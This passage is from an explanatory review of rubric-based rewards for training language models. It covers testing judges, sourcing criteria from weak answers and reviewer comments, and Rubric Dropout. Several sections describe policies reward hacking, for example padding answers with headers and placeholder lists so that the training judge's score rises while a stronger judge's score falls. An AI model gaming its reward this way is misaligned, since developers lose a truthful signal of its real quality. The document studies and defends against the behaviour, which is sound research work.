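- **Test the judge in both directions.** The author marks an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks that it does. One judge failed a poem on "avoid alliteration" because of the phrase "his heart". Defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants solved the problem.

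Mahmoud and colleagues found that partial credit for compound criteria was the most common type of judge error, so combining requirements into one criterion makes sense mainly when meeting only one of them is worthless or harmful.

Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts with rubrics that followed all their rules. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its scores on two outside tests of instruction following also rose, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. These results, from a single run, show that the rubrics work, but they don't show which rules are responsible because Mehta and colleagues did not train on rubrics that broke any of them.

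### Why faults are harder to list than merits

An author can work out most of what a good answer should contain from the question or a reference answer. There are far more possible faults, and which ones matter depends on what the policy tends to get wrong. The subject itself suggests the criterion "Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", but few authors would think to forbid the claim about taking the tablets an hour apart. A general criterion such as "Makes no false claims" would cover that claim, but only if the judge spots the error.

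Flawed answers can show a rubric's author what to forbid. Zhang and colleagues found that 56.5% of new penalties and prohibitions and 67.2% of error corrections came from weaker answers rather than stronger ones.

Criteria can also come from experts' criticism. Yoshida and colleagues had a model infer a rubric from reviewers' margin comments on drafts, then use it to predict the comments on particular passages. After each round, the model compared its predictions with the real comments and revised the criteria it had used. On nine reviewing tasks, the match between predicted and real comments averaged 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement.

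Yoshida and colleagues compared the learned rubric with an existing one for the six tasks that had one. Refinement raised coverage of the existing rubric from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10, while precision (freedom from inappropriate criteria) fell from 7.99 to 7.80. Overall agreement rose in four of the six tasks and fell in cybersecurity and education. More than half of the total gain in coverage came from the health task.

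These scores don't show that real criticism leads to a complete rubric, because in all six domains a model had written the comments from the existing rubric. The method was recovering a list that had already shaped its data. In the rubric built from real comments on research proposals, eight of the nine criteria describe faults. Reviewers mostly write about what is wrong, and only about faults in the drafts they see. They may never mention a merit that every draft has or a trick that only a trained policy would use. Criticism is therefore most useful for adding criteria about faults to a rubric that already lists the merits.

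Some reward hacks work on almost any prompt, and a developer can forbid those once for the whole dataset. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to its rubrics to discourage them. For example, a criterion could penalise an answer for announcing that it meets the requirements. Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.7 points on a test of instruction following, but the full training method also included a specially trained rubric writer and judge. Fixed criteria can block only hacks that someone has already noticed. Rezaei and colleagues got mixed results when they added general requirements to every prompt.

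### Ignoring part of the rubric at each step

A policy can exploit a weak criterion more easily if that criterion counts toward the reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops a random fraction f of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

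The judge must score every answer in a GRPO group on the same subset of criteria. Suppose it instead scored answer A on the blood pressure warning and clarity, and answer D only on the advice to ask a pharmacist. A would earn 5 of 7 points, or 0.71, while D, the rambling answer, would earn 3 of 3, or 1.0. Training would reinforce D over A only because the judge scored D on an easier criterion.

Dropout doesn't change the average direction of training, at least before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Let cₖ be the number of points by which criterion k puts an answer ahead of its group's average. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, the answer's total lead has

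average = (1 − f)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

variance = f(1 − f)(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. This noise may therefore slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

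Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If a rubric contains both "advises asking a pharmacist or doctor" and "recommends professional advice before taking ibuprofen", dropping each independently with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it removes both half the time.

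### Measuring the decline with two judges

To test whether dropout reduces reward hacking, Yang and colleagues had both the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) score the policy's answers to benchmark questions every 20 steps. The benchmark rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. A constant bias in either judge would shift its scores up or down but could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose, although a bias that changed along with the policy could.

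In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
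| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping half the criteria slowed the decline in the science score but did not stop it. By step 600, the score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a much better policy than continuing to train with dropout, but finding that peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token.

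In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none, so more dropout isn't always better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers also lowered the score, from 28.2% to 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reweighting put more pressure on criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

The smaller gains could easily be chance. Nearly every setting had one run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while the single run without dropout scored 23.2%. Their main results use the higher score, a gain of 3.0 points, but the lower score would show no gain. Block dropout's reported advantage of 2.8 points in that setting compares the later run of each kind. In the earlier runs,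 block dropout was 1.1 points behind. The seven-point gain for the larger policy in science is more convincing, though it also rests on one run per setting.

### Can dropout protect a quality that no criterion mentions?

Dropout can't directly reward a quality the rubric doesn't mention. Answers A and B meet the same criteria in the original ibuprofen rubric, so they earn the same reward under every subset of it, and training never favours A for leaving out the false claim. More generally, if high-scoring answers tend to lack some quality, dropout doesn't change that tendency on average.

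Dropout doesn't correct an unbalanced rubric either. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed mostly reward answers for including things, and a random half of such a rubric will usually be about as unbalanced. At some steps, dropout will also remove the only criterion that penalises a fault. Yang and colleagues mention that a developer could exempt vital criteria from dropout, but they did not test this.

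Dropout could still help indirectly if the policy damages a quality the rubric doesn't mention by exploiting a criterion it does contain. For example, a policy might learn to fill its answers with headings because they satisfy "is well organised", leaving less room for useful content. If dropout slowed that habit, it would also slow the loss of content. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. With half the criteria dropped, the larger policies improved most on benchmark criteria that required substance, which in science included comparisons and limitations.

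Those criteria were absent from the training rubrics, so the improvement is some evidence of an indirect benefit. But the training rubrics may have covered similar qualities with different wording, and both judges marked answers against a list. Yang and colleagues did not ask judges to compare the policies without a rubric or to count false claims, so their results can't show whether dropout protects a quality that both lists omit.
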